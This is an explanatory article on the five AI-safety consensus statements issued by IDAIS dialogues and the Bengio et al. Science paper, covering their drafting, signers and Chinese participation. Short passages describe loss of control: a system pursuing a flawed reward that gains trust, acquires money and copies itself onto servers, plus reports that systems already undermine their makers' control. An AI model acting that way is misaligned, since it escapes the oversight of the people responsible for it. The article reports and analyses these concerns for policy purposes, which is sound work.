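# Detailed policy consensus statements by leading AI scientists, 2023 to 2025

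## The five documents and how they came about

Between October 2023 and July 2025, groups of senior AI scientists and governance experts from China, North America and Europe issued five texts on how to handle the gravest risks from advanced AI. Four are the closing statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of closed meetings held near Oxford and then in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The other is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (the "Science paper"), a policy article by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues, published in *Science* in May 2024.

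Across the five policy documents, the signers asked governments to keep a register of the most powerful models, listed behaviours that no AI system should ever show, and wanted developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before releasing it. In three of the documents, they also asked for one third of AI research budgets to go to safety. No government is a party to the documents, and none of them is binding.

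Bringing together scientists of different nationalities was part of the purpose. Leading Western scientists had warned for years that future AI systems could be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but it was unclear for most of the five years up to 2024 whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared this worry (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

### Four terms that recur

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model leaves the frontier once better ones overtake it. Bengio and colleagues use the term for "the few most powerful systems" and want regulators to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research.

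Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it does well on a very large body of data, and a developer can estimate the total number of arithmetic operations before the run begins. Capability is much harder to know in advance, which is one reason to write a rule in terms of compute. The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), allows for thresholds based on either compute or capability.

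The Science paper gives figures for how fast this quantity was growing. Each year, investment in training the best models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. The first two together increase raw compute about fourfold a year, and the third brings the effective growth to about tenfold (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). The authors also thought that technology companies had enough cash for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones.

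Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The Oxford signers, whose statement appears in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), treated it as a near-term danger. They wrote that users could easily get around the safety filters of the time, and that frontier systems might soon be good enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction.

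Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Bengio and colleagues explain how even a well-meaning developer could lose control. Developers train a system with a reward signal, a score for good behaviour that usually fails to capture everything they want, so the system learns to pursue what the score literally measures. The training data also never covers every situation, so the system may pursue the wrong goal in a new one. If it is skilled enough at hacking, persuasion and planning, it could then gain people's trust, acquire money, and copy itself onto servers around the world as computer worms do. Bengio and colleagues add that people could lose control even if the AI does no plotting, because companies and armies may hand decisions over to AI and cut back on human checks to keep up with competitors who become faster and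 cheaper by doing so.

### Two earlier open letters

Two public appeals preceded the five documents in spring 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made one concrete demand, that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,100 people signed within a week of the letter's date, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and the institute later counted 31,810 signers. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but makes no demand. The organisers kept it short because they thought experts found it difficult to voice their most severe concerns.

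The pause letter is a little closer to the five documents than it looks, because it also asks lawmakers for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Most of these proposals reappear in the five documents. But the letter lists them in one sentence, with no threshold for who must comply and no amount of money, and few readers remember anything except the proposed six-month pause.

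### Conveners, organisers and hosts

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. All four also co-wrote the Science paper, so it is worth reading with the IDAIS statements even though it did not come out of a dialogue. Hinton, another Turing laureate and the best-known signatory of the later statements, did not sign the Oxford statement but did sign the Beijing one.

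FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches how to make AI systems trustworthy, organised and facilitated the first meeting with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, as FAR.AI Staff (2023) wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to develop that meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. According to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum began as a project under FAR.AI's financial sponsorship and became independent in the second half of 2024. The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the dialogues' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

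Each later meeting also had local partners: the Beijing Academy of AI in March 2024, the Berggruen Institute in Venice, and, in Shanghai, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. The organisers, hosts and signers overlap a good deal. Heide and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, signed all four statements.

### The documents in order

The table uses three more terms. A red line is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never show or have. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. A safe-by-design system is safe because of how it is built, so developers do not have to add safeguards afterwards.

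| Document | Place | Meeting | Publication | Signers | Main theme | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford statement | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | 31 October 2023 | 19 | Coordinated action on AI safety | Registration of models above a capability threshold; independent audits; red lines with immediate shutdown; one third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing statement | Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Text dated 11 March 2024, organisers' announcement 17 March | 24 | Red lines | Five red lines; registration of models and training runs; market access only for countries that meet global standards; one third of budgets |
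| Science paper | No meeting | None | 20 May 2024 (first version 24 October 2023) | 25 authors | Preparing for rapid progress | Safety cases; deep access for outside auditors; rules that tighten automatically as capabilities grow; one third of budgets |
| Venice statement | Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Text dated 8 September 2024, organisers' announcement 15 September | 31 or 33 | AI safety as a global public good | Emergency preparedness agreements; safety cases above set capability thresholds; funds for safety and verification research |
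| Shanghai statement | Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | At the end of the meeting | 32 | Deception by AI systems and loss of control | Safety assurance from developers; red lines that outsiders can verify; research on safe-by-design systems |

The number of Venice signatories is uncertain because the organisers' records differ. The list published under the statement has 31 names, but the biographies on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* site mark 33 people as signatories. The two extra are Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist. Zhang was one of the conveners in Venice, so an error in the list seems more likely than a refusal to sign.

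The British government had invited other governments to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which opened on 1 November 2023, and the scientists published two texts beforehand to reach the delegates. The first version of what became the Science paper appeared on 24 October, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI presented it as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). The Oxford statement followed a week later, on the eve of the summit. Its signers had met from 18 to 20 October, as Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, reported in Chinese. More than twenty scientists and governance experts attended the meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, but only some of them signed.

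Some later accounts get the date or place of this meeting wrong. The IDAIS site gives 31 October, which is the publication date. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024), a magazine article about the Venice meeting, places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park, where the governments' summit was held. The two events are easy to confuse because their names are alike, they were less than two weeks apart, and several of the Chinese signers also attended the summit.

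With no summit to aim for, the participants in the second dialogue took their text directly to officials. On the first day in Beijing, the scientists discussed their research and possible regulation and agreed on the statement. On the second, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. Officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), though this is the organisers' account of a private conversation and doesn't commit the officials to anything. The statement is narrower and more specific than the Oxford one, listing five red lines where the Oxford signers had only recommended that somebody define them. As a precedent, the scientists cited the Cold War, when scientists and governments on both sides worked together to avert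 a nuclear catastrophe.

Two months later, on 20 May 2024, Science published the final version of the paper, one day before governments met in Seoul for the second AI summit. In a University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the authors complained of too little progress in the six months since Bletchley, and one of them, the Oxford engineer Philip Torr, said it was time to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". The university also called the article the first agreement on policy priorities by such a large and international group of experts. That may be right if one counts from the October version, but by May 2024 the Beijing statement already had 24 signers from Asia, Europe and North America, one fewer than the Science paper. Unlike any of the statements, the article was peer reviewed and had room for several pages of argument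 and references. The database Scopus lists 232 citations of the paper by Bengio and colleagues.

In Venice, in September 2024, the participants discussed how to enforce the red lines, a question left open at the Beijing meeting. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), dates the meeting from the 6th to the 8th, while the IDAIS site gives the 5th as the start date. Again there was no official event alongside, and the scientists agreed on a text before presenting it to visitors from politics, this time including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signers welcomed the two summits and the AI safety institutes that states had set up as a result, but asked for considerably more, up to an international regime that would prevent the development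 of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

The fourth dialogue ended in Shanghai on 25 July 2025, ten months after the third and the day before the World AI Conference opened in the same city. The conference is China's foremost AI event, and Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter by a Beijing consultancy whose head also signed the statement, reports that several signers went on from the closed meeting to speak at the conference. Hinton and Bengio gave keynote speeches, and Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield sat on a panel. The participants had also presented their statement to senior officials and to executives of Chinese technology companies.

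Not everyone who signed a statement attended the meeting in person. Bengio took part in the Shanghai dialogue remotely, as Gu (2025) reported in the Chinese news article *"AI Godfather" Hinton, Andrew Yao and Other Scientists*. FAR.AI counted Hinton among the attendees in Beijing in 2024, but Concordia AI believes that he first visited China in the summer of 2025. If that is correct, he must have joined the Beijing meeting remotely too.

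Over these 21 months the signers described the risk as increasingly near. At Oxford they wrote that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades", in Beijing "within our lifetimes", and in Venice that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time". In Shanghai they first cited behaviour that researchers had already observed: "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. Concordia AI also noted this change and took it as a sign of greater urgency, but found much of the rest familiar from earlier statements. A fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, dealt mainly with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

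## How small groups agreed on detailed texts

The participants in a dialogue produce their statement within two to four days, following much the same process each time. The conveners and organisers invite a few dozen people, who meet in private and discuss the issues before drafting the text. Those who agree with the result sign it as individuals. The organisers publish the statement in English and Chinese, and the scientists present it to officials or company executives, usually before going home.

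### From invitation to signature

The 24 participants in Beijing settled their statement in a single day. That is very little time to write a policy text from nothing, so somebody probably brought a draft, or at least an outline. The organisers do not name the people who write the drafts. In Venice, according to IDAIS, the first day had sessions on AI safety institutes, verification, international governance and early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels that trigger stricter testing before a system gets near a red line. Tsinghua University reported that participants at the 2026 London dialogue drafted and signed their text within three days.

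Participants do not have to sign the statements. More than twenty people attended the Oxford meeting, and 19 signed. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai dialogue, which his laboratory co-hosted, but he is not listed as a signer. The organisers have not said why some participants did not sign, and an employer's rules could be the reason as easily as disagreement.

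Signatories sign in a personal capacity. The Oxford list that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published gives a post and an employer for 18 of its 19 names. The exception is Karine Perset, who is listed by name alone. She works on AI policy at the OECD, an organisation of governments.

Not every signer helped write the text. Mary Robinson joined the Venice meeting on its second day, along with the policymakers to whom the scientists presented their statement, and then signed it. The number of signers is therefore only a rough guide to how many people argued over the wording.

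### An older model: the Pugwash conferences

Scientists had used a similar method for nuclear weapons. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signers warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to meet, but they proposed no particular arms-control measure. The Pugwash conferences took up that work. They began in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name and brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain. The sequence was similar in 2023, when a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI came out in May and the first dialogue met in October.

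Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, write that the Pugwash conferences get some of the credit for the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Noema adds the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and notes that the conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. It is hard to say how much of this credit Pugwash deserves, because its scientists influenced governments mostly through private conversation, and the governments had their own reasons to sign.

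Guest and colleagues wrote their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, as a manual for organising talks on AI safety between Chinese and American experts. It came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the Oxford statement. One of its three authors, Fynn Heide, also signed that statement and was its press contact, so the manual is probably the best available guide to how the organisers think. It doesn't evaluate their meetings, and its authors admit to limited experience with such dialogues. They drew instead on three precedents (Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and a series of workshops on AI ethics) and on handbooks of track-two diplomacy, talks on matters of state between people who do not officially represent their governments.

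Much of the handbooks' advice is about getting people to stop negotiating. Technical questions should have a firm place on the agenda, because they more often have an answer everyone can accept, and because people who have solved a technical problem together find it easier to discuss policy afterwards. Participants may use what they hear but must not reveal who said it, so they can try out an idea without having to defend it at home. If the whole group is stuck, the organisers can pass the question to a few people with a common background. One handbook gives the example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, who may understand each other better than the rest of their delegations do.

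Facilitators can also point out what neither side has noticed. That handbook's author once chaired a meeting where each side thought its own politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. The deadlock ended when he explained this to them.

The dialogues have followed only some of this advice. Guest and colleagues recommend neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland, but the first four dialogues alternated between Europe and China. They also suggest that organisers consider keeping some participants' names from the public, whereas IDAIS publishes the name of everyone who signs. They favour inviting people from third countries so that the talks look less like a contest between two powers. However, they warn that most other countries with leading AI researchers are American allies, so the Chinese participants could feel outnumbered.

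Guest and colleagues also report problems with Pugwash. Much of its money came from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism, so the conferences lost credibility in the United States. President Johnson's administration avoided contact with them for fear of political attacks. The Safe AI Forum refuses money from corporate AI laboratories, which guards against a similar suspicion. Soviet participants also had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expect the same of Chinese participants in talks on AI.

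They think much of such a meeting's influence comes from what participants tell their own institutions in private. They consider a public text optional, though useful, partly because each side learns from it that experts on the other side are worried too. If they are right, the wording of the statements shows only part of what the dialogues achieve.

### The signers

The four official lists contain 106 signatures from 58 people. Thirty people signed once, 14 signed twice and eight signed three times. Six signed all four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave and Heide. Ya-Qin Zhang would be the seventh if his absence from the Venice list is a mistake.

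| Statement | Signers | Had signed before | New | Computer scientists (approximate) | Staff of FAR.AI or the Safe AI Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 19 | – | 19 | 13 | 2 |
| Beijing | 24 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 2 |
| Venice | 31 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 5 |
| Shanghai | 32 | 21 | 11 | 17 | 4 |

(Heide, whom the table counts as staff throughout, was a research scholar at another institute at the time of the Oxford meeting.)

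About 31 of the 58 are computer scientists, counting the heads of AI companies and borderline cases such as Max Tegmark, a physicist who now works on machine learning. Their share fell from roughly 70 per cent in the first two statements to about half in the last two, as the organisers brought in more lawyers, diplomats and heads of foundations. Newspapers usually describe the 58 as "leading AI scientists", which is accurate for the best-known names but not for the whole list.

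In Venice, six of the 31 signers worked for the organisers or the host: four members of the Safe AI Forum, Gleave of FAR.AI, and Dawn Nakagawa, the president of the Berggruen Institute. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI, the local partner, signed the Beijing statement. People whose job is to bring about an agreement have an obvious interest in reaching one, so these signatures add little weight to the statements, whose authority rests on people like Hinton, Bengio and Yao.

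Guest and colleagues saw a trade-off in how many newcomers to invite. Newcomers broaden the group, while returning participants trust each other and already know the rules. The organisers have moved towards returning participants. People who had signed before made up 46 per cent of the signers in Beijing, 52 per cent in Venice and 66 per cent in Shanghai.

### How 25 authors wrote the Science paper

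Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, two younger researchers, led the work on the Science paper. They are listed last, with a note that they contributed equally. The other authors include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Nine of the 25 authors have also signed at least one IDAIS statement.

A co-author of the first version, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI also published, commented online that they were pleased leading academics from China and the West had written it "with no participation from industry". That is true only in a narrow sense. In the acknowledgements of the final version, Bengio and colleagues disclose that Jeff Clune advises Google DeepMind, that Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind after the group wrote the manuscript, and that Hadfield advised OpenAI on policy until 2023. Shai Shalev-Shwartz is the chief technology officer of Mobileye,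 which makes driver-assistance systems, and several other authors have founded or run technology companies.

Between October 2023 and May 2024 the authors revised the text heavily:

| Subject | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 24 | 25 (Trevor Darrell of Berkeley joined) |
| Registration | "Model registration" | Key information on frontier systems and their data sets, throughout their life cycle |
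| Access for testing | Regulators, before release | Outside auditors, on site, from the start of development, with access to the model's internals and permission to train it further |
| Burden of proof | No explicit rule | On developers, who must present safety cases |
| Adjusting to progress | Standards that depend on a model's capabilities | Requirements that tighten automatically at set milestones and relax if progress slows |
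| Stopping development | Governments must be ready to "pause" it | Governments must be ready to "halt" both development and deployment |
| Areas of safety research | 5 | 9 |
| Safety spending | At least one third of AI research budgets | At least one third of AI research budgets |

Most of these changes make the paper more specific, and the largest is the shift in the burden of proof. In October the authors relied on regulators to test advanced systems for dangerous capabilities. By May they doubted that governments could build the necessary expertise fast enough, and they had concluded that tests easily miss problems. They therefore asked developers, who know their own systems best, to make the argument for safety, and governments to check it. The word "pause", which many readers would have connected with the open letter of March 2023, disappeared. The demand remained at least as strong,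 because "halt" now covered deployment too.

The authors also became more polite about governments. In October they wrote that AI had no governance frameworks comparable to those for medicines or nuclear energy. In May they credited China, the United States, the European Union and Britain with "positive steps" but called the existing plans far too weak.

In the abstract of the accepted manuscript, the authors still call their work a "short consensus paper", although they also report a lack of consensus about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The abstract printed in *Science*, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues reproduced when they announced the article online, no longer contains the phrase "consensus paper" and mentions disagreement only about how to manage the risks. The University of Oxford nevertheless presented the article to the press as "an expert consensus paper".

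It is also unclear how fully each author endorsed the final draft. Kahneman died in March 2024, two months before publication. When a reader of the announcement asked about his authorship, a member of the team replied that they had looked into academic custom and decided to keep him. The team member added that, if he remembered correctly, the other authors had not gone through another round of approval for the final edits either. This isn't unusual for a journal article with many authors, but it means a few people settled the final wording. In that respect, a name on the Science paper may mean slightly less than a signature under a finished statement.

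### What the signers fixed and what they left open

The Oxford and Beijing statements and the Science paper all called for at least one third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety, and demanded no other specific quantity. The Venice signers asked for research funds without naming a share. None of the groups gave a value for any threshold.

Other details are exact, even in the Oxford statement, which is only about 500 words long. Its signers wanted registration to cover the creation, sale and use of a model, including open-source copies and derivatives. If a system crossed a red line, the order to shut it down would apply to all copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show that those models are safe during training as well as before release. The signers did not decide which models are advanced enough, what the red lines are, or how a government should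 punish a developer who ignores them.

The groups used words like "certain", "unduly" and "could", which are not equally vague. A sceptic could argue that the groups agreed only because each signer can read these words as they like.

The Oxford signers wanted registration for models "above a certain capability threshold". They left the threshold unspecified, but a legislator could insert a value and have a usable rule. One signer may have had GPT-4 in mind and another something far more powerful, and they would have disagreed if asked for a figure. But they did agree that there should be a register and on what it should cover, which is substantial.

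In Beijing, the signers wrote that no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence", as quoted by Silicon UK. A numerical limit would not help here, because influence has no unit of measurement. Without "unduly", the sentence would forbid a program to request more computing time or win customers for its owner, and few people would want such a ban. The word limits the ban to improper increases, but each signer can decide what counts as improper. The sceptic is right about this sentence, which records only a shared belief that an AI system can have too much power.

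In the third sentence, which is from the Science paper, Bengio and colleagues say governments should be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems, such as autonomous ones that "could circumvent human control". The sentence doesn't specify how likely that has to be, and they also write that tests sometimes reveal dangerous capabilities but cannot reliably rule them out. On a strict reading, then, the rule applies to every powerful autonomous model whose developer cannot show that it is controllable, while on a loose reading it applies only to a model that has already escaped its controls in a test. Bengio and colleagues presumably meant something close to the strict reading, since elsewhere in the paper they put the burden of proof on developers.

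The signers could be firmer when there was something definite to check. Another of the Beijing red lines forbids a system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", so an inspector could at least ask who gave the approval and when. The ban includes building new systems of similar or greater ability, according to the explanation quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024).

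There is some evidence that vague wording inflates agreement. Guest and colleagues describe a survey of 51 experts who judged 50 safety practices for AI companies. A majority supported all but one of the practices, and 98 per cent agreed with each of the five most popular, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. The researchers who ran the survey suspected that agreement was so high partly because they had described the practices abstractly. Guest and colleagues therefore advised that dialogues should make such proposals more concrete while keeping all participants in agreement. Heide therefore knew of the problem when he signed the Oxford statement.

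Individual scientists' comments in the Oxford press release suggest where the group compromised. Russell said of developers who cannot demonstrate safety that "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Under the joint English text, developers of the most advanced models "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines, but there is no explicit ban for those who fail.

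The Chinese text is closer to Russell's position. It says developers "must" prove to regulators that their systems will not cross the red lines "in order to obtain the regulators' approval", which sounds like a licence. In the English text, the signers believe AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese verb is nearer to "will". The Chinese is softer where the English calls AI safety a "global public good", an economist's term for something that benefits everyone and that markets tend to underprovide. The Chinese phrase there is the world's "common interest", though by the Venice meeting the translators were using the economic term in Chinese too. The organisers printed the two Oxford texts one after the other and did not say which prevails if they differ. The differences may only reflect hasty translation, a problem Guest and colleagues had foreseen when they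 advised organisers to draw up a bilingual glossary, but they leave some doubt about whether all 19 people signed quite the same thing.

### Does the choice of guests produce the consensus?

The organisers made consensus easier to reach by choosing people who were likely to agree. Guest and colleagues recommend participants who want to solve the problem under discussion, follow the rules of the meeting and look beyond official positions. That is sensible advice for a productive meeting, but it excludes people who doubt that the problem exists. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival, is on none of the lists. The growing share of returning signers also suggests that the organisers favoured people who were likely to agree.

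The participants were also already familiar with the proposals. Guest and colleagues had offered organisers a list of measures to discuss, including licences for the largest training runs, safety tests by third parties and the tracking of large computing clusters. The Oxford signers asked for much the same measures, but with registration instead of licences. The list drew heavily on two papers from earlier in 2023. Hadfield, Bengio and Robert Trager, who have all signed IDAIS statements, each co-wrote at least one of them. So the dialogues mainly tested whether Chinese scientists would accept policies that were already popular among Western specialists.

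Organisers can also get agreement by keeping a subject off the agenda. Guest and colleagues advise against much discussion of military uses, because it makes people think about winning. Autonomous weapons are not among the five Beijing red lines. A 2025 meeting in Athens had a wider agenda, and its participants proposed seven areas for red lines, including lethal autonomous weapons, manipulation and human rights. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) warns that the specific proposals "do not represent full consensus among participants", only ideas with notable support. Reporting the discussion this way is more candid, but it makes the proposals easier for ministers to ignore.

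The best reply to these objections is that the signers don't need to represent their profession. A common argument against regulation in the West was that China would never go along with it. One reader welcomed the October 2023 paper because they were tired of hearing "but China will get there first!" whenever somebody proposed to slow down. A single agreement between well-placed people on both sides is a counterexample to the claim that the two sides cannot agree, even if someone picked those people carefully. The organisers selected people for their concern about AI, but they selected them from both sides of the political divide they wanted to bridge.

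This reply is convincing only against that one argument. It does not show that AI scientists in general want registration or safety cases, and its strength depends on how freely the Chinese participants signed and how much influence they have in China.

The texts also have overlapping contributors, so each new one should not be counted as independent confirmation of the last. Fourteen people steered the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a later international text on AI safety. Eight of them had signed an IDAIS statement, and a ninth, Tegan Maharaj, had co-written the Science paper. Mindermann was again one of the lead writers.

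Larger groups usually agree on less detail. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries worked under Bengio on a report for the British government, and they made no policy recommendations, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But a large group can agree on something specific. In October 2026 about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards for AI, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. The body would also supervise AI systems and record every failure to control or contain one, according to CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026), which counted 420 signers from more than thirty countries. These signers were also self-selected, since people who disagree with an open letter don't sign it,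 but they didn't need an invitation to a closed meeting.

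## The Chinese signers and what their signatures show

Of the 58 people who signed an IDAIS statement, 25 work in China. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four of them among the 19 signers at Oxford, 13 among the 24 in Beijing, 11 among the 31 in Venice and 15 among the 32 in Shanghai. Their participation distinguishes the statements from earlier appeals by Western researchers. How much their signatures add depends on who they are, how free they were to sign, and whether anything changed in China afterwards.

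### Who they are

| Type | Signers | Relation to the state |
|---|---|---|
| University scientists (7) | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xu Wei and He Tianxing (Tsinghua), Yang Yaodong (Peking University), Pan Xudong (Fudan), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Work for public institutions; some also advise the government |
| Policy scholars and former officials (3) | Xue Lan and Fu Ying (Tsinghua), Gao Qiqi (Fudan) | Xue advises the cabinet; Fu is a former vice-minister |
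| State-backed laboratories and institutes (8) | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (Beijing Academy of AI); Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao and Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Laboratory); Wei Kai and Hu Naying (CAICT) | Closest to the state; CAICT belongs to a ministry |
| Companies and investors (6) | Zhang Peng and Tang Jie (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance), Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Tian Tian (RealAI), Edward Tian (China Broadband Capital) | Commercial firms under state regulation |
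| Consultancy (1) | Brian Tse (Concordia AI) | Has worked with CAICT on safety practices |

Seven of the 25 hold posts at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, explain why that matters. In China, academics are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership, and university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, who keep research in line with national aims. (Guest also co-wrote the manual on dialogues from 2023.)

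Yao is China's only Turing laureate, and Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. He is one of the bluntest people on any of the lists. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction and signed both 2023 open letters. In China, he sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy and directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety.

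Xue Lan is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms require that AI always remain under human control. Fu Ying is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks for years. IDAIS lists her without mentioning any post.

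The Beijing Academy of AI is a government-backed research centre on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its two signers chair working groups in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium through which the ministry guides companies.

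People in such positions can't sign just anything. Yao has signed five joint statements with foreign scientists since 2023, including the one in London, and is unlikely to have done so if the leadership had objected. The signatures therefore show at least official tolerance, but not that anybody told him to sign. His language goes well beyond the government's.

### Companies on and off the lists

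Zhang Peng, the head of the AI developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, signed in Beijing. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, neither had voiced much concern about frontier AI before, and their signatures did not commit either company to any safety measure. But two months later, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to set risk thresholds and act on them. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, and a co-founder of the start-up StepFun signed in Shanghai.

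Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei or Moonshot is on any of the lists of signers. This is a serious gap, because DeepSeek and Moonshot made the two Chinese models that drew the strongest reactions in the United States, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

The missing companies do take part in other safety efforts. Huawei and the research institutes of Alibaba and Tencent are among the co-founders of a domestic network for discussing AI safety, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *West Bund Dialogue* (2024). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent also signed Chinese industry commitments in December 2024. Their lawyers may find it easier to approve a text drafted with Chinese institutions than one drafted with foreign professors, or the organisers may never have invited the companies.

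### Officials in the room

The scientists' best-documented contact with Chinese officials came on 24 July 2025, the third day of the Shanghai dialogue, when Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt also attended. But the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes the visitors as guests of the World AI Conference, and Chen spoke to them of AI as a strategic priority for the city's development. Hinton later met a vice-minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised loss of control at both meetings, but the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed.

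So the scientists had access to very senior people, and the authorities were willing to have the dialogue in China twice, but neither fact amounts to endorsement. No signer lists a post in a Chinese government department, unless the two CAICT researchers count, and the officials who heard the statements in Beijing and Shanghai made no public promises. The three Chinese participants with the most government experience, Fu, Xue and Zeng, joined the Venice meeting only remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang* (2024), but they did sign the statement.

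### One word for safety and security

English speakers distinguish safety, which is about accidents and harmful behaviour, from security, which is about attackers. In Chinese, *anquan* (安全) covers both.

| Text | English | Chinese | Closer translation of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford statement | "information security and model safety" | 信息安全和模型安全 | *Anquan* both times |
| Beijing statement, title | Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence | 北京AI安全国际共识 | Beijing international consensus on AI *anquan* |
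| Venice statement | "safety case" | 论证; 安全案例; 安全报告 | Argument; *anquan* case; *anquan* report |
| Venice statement | "tripwires" | 预警触发点; 预警机制 | Warning triggers; warning mechanism |
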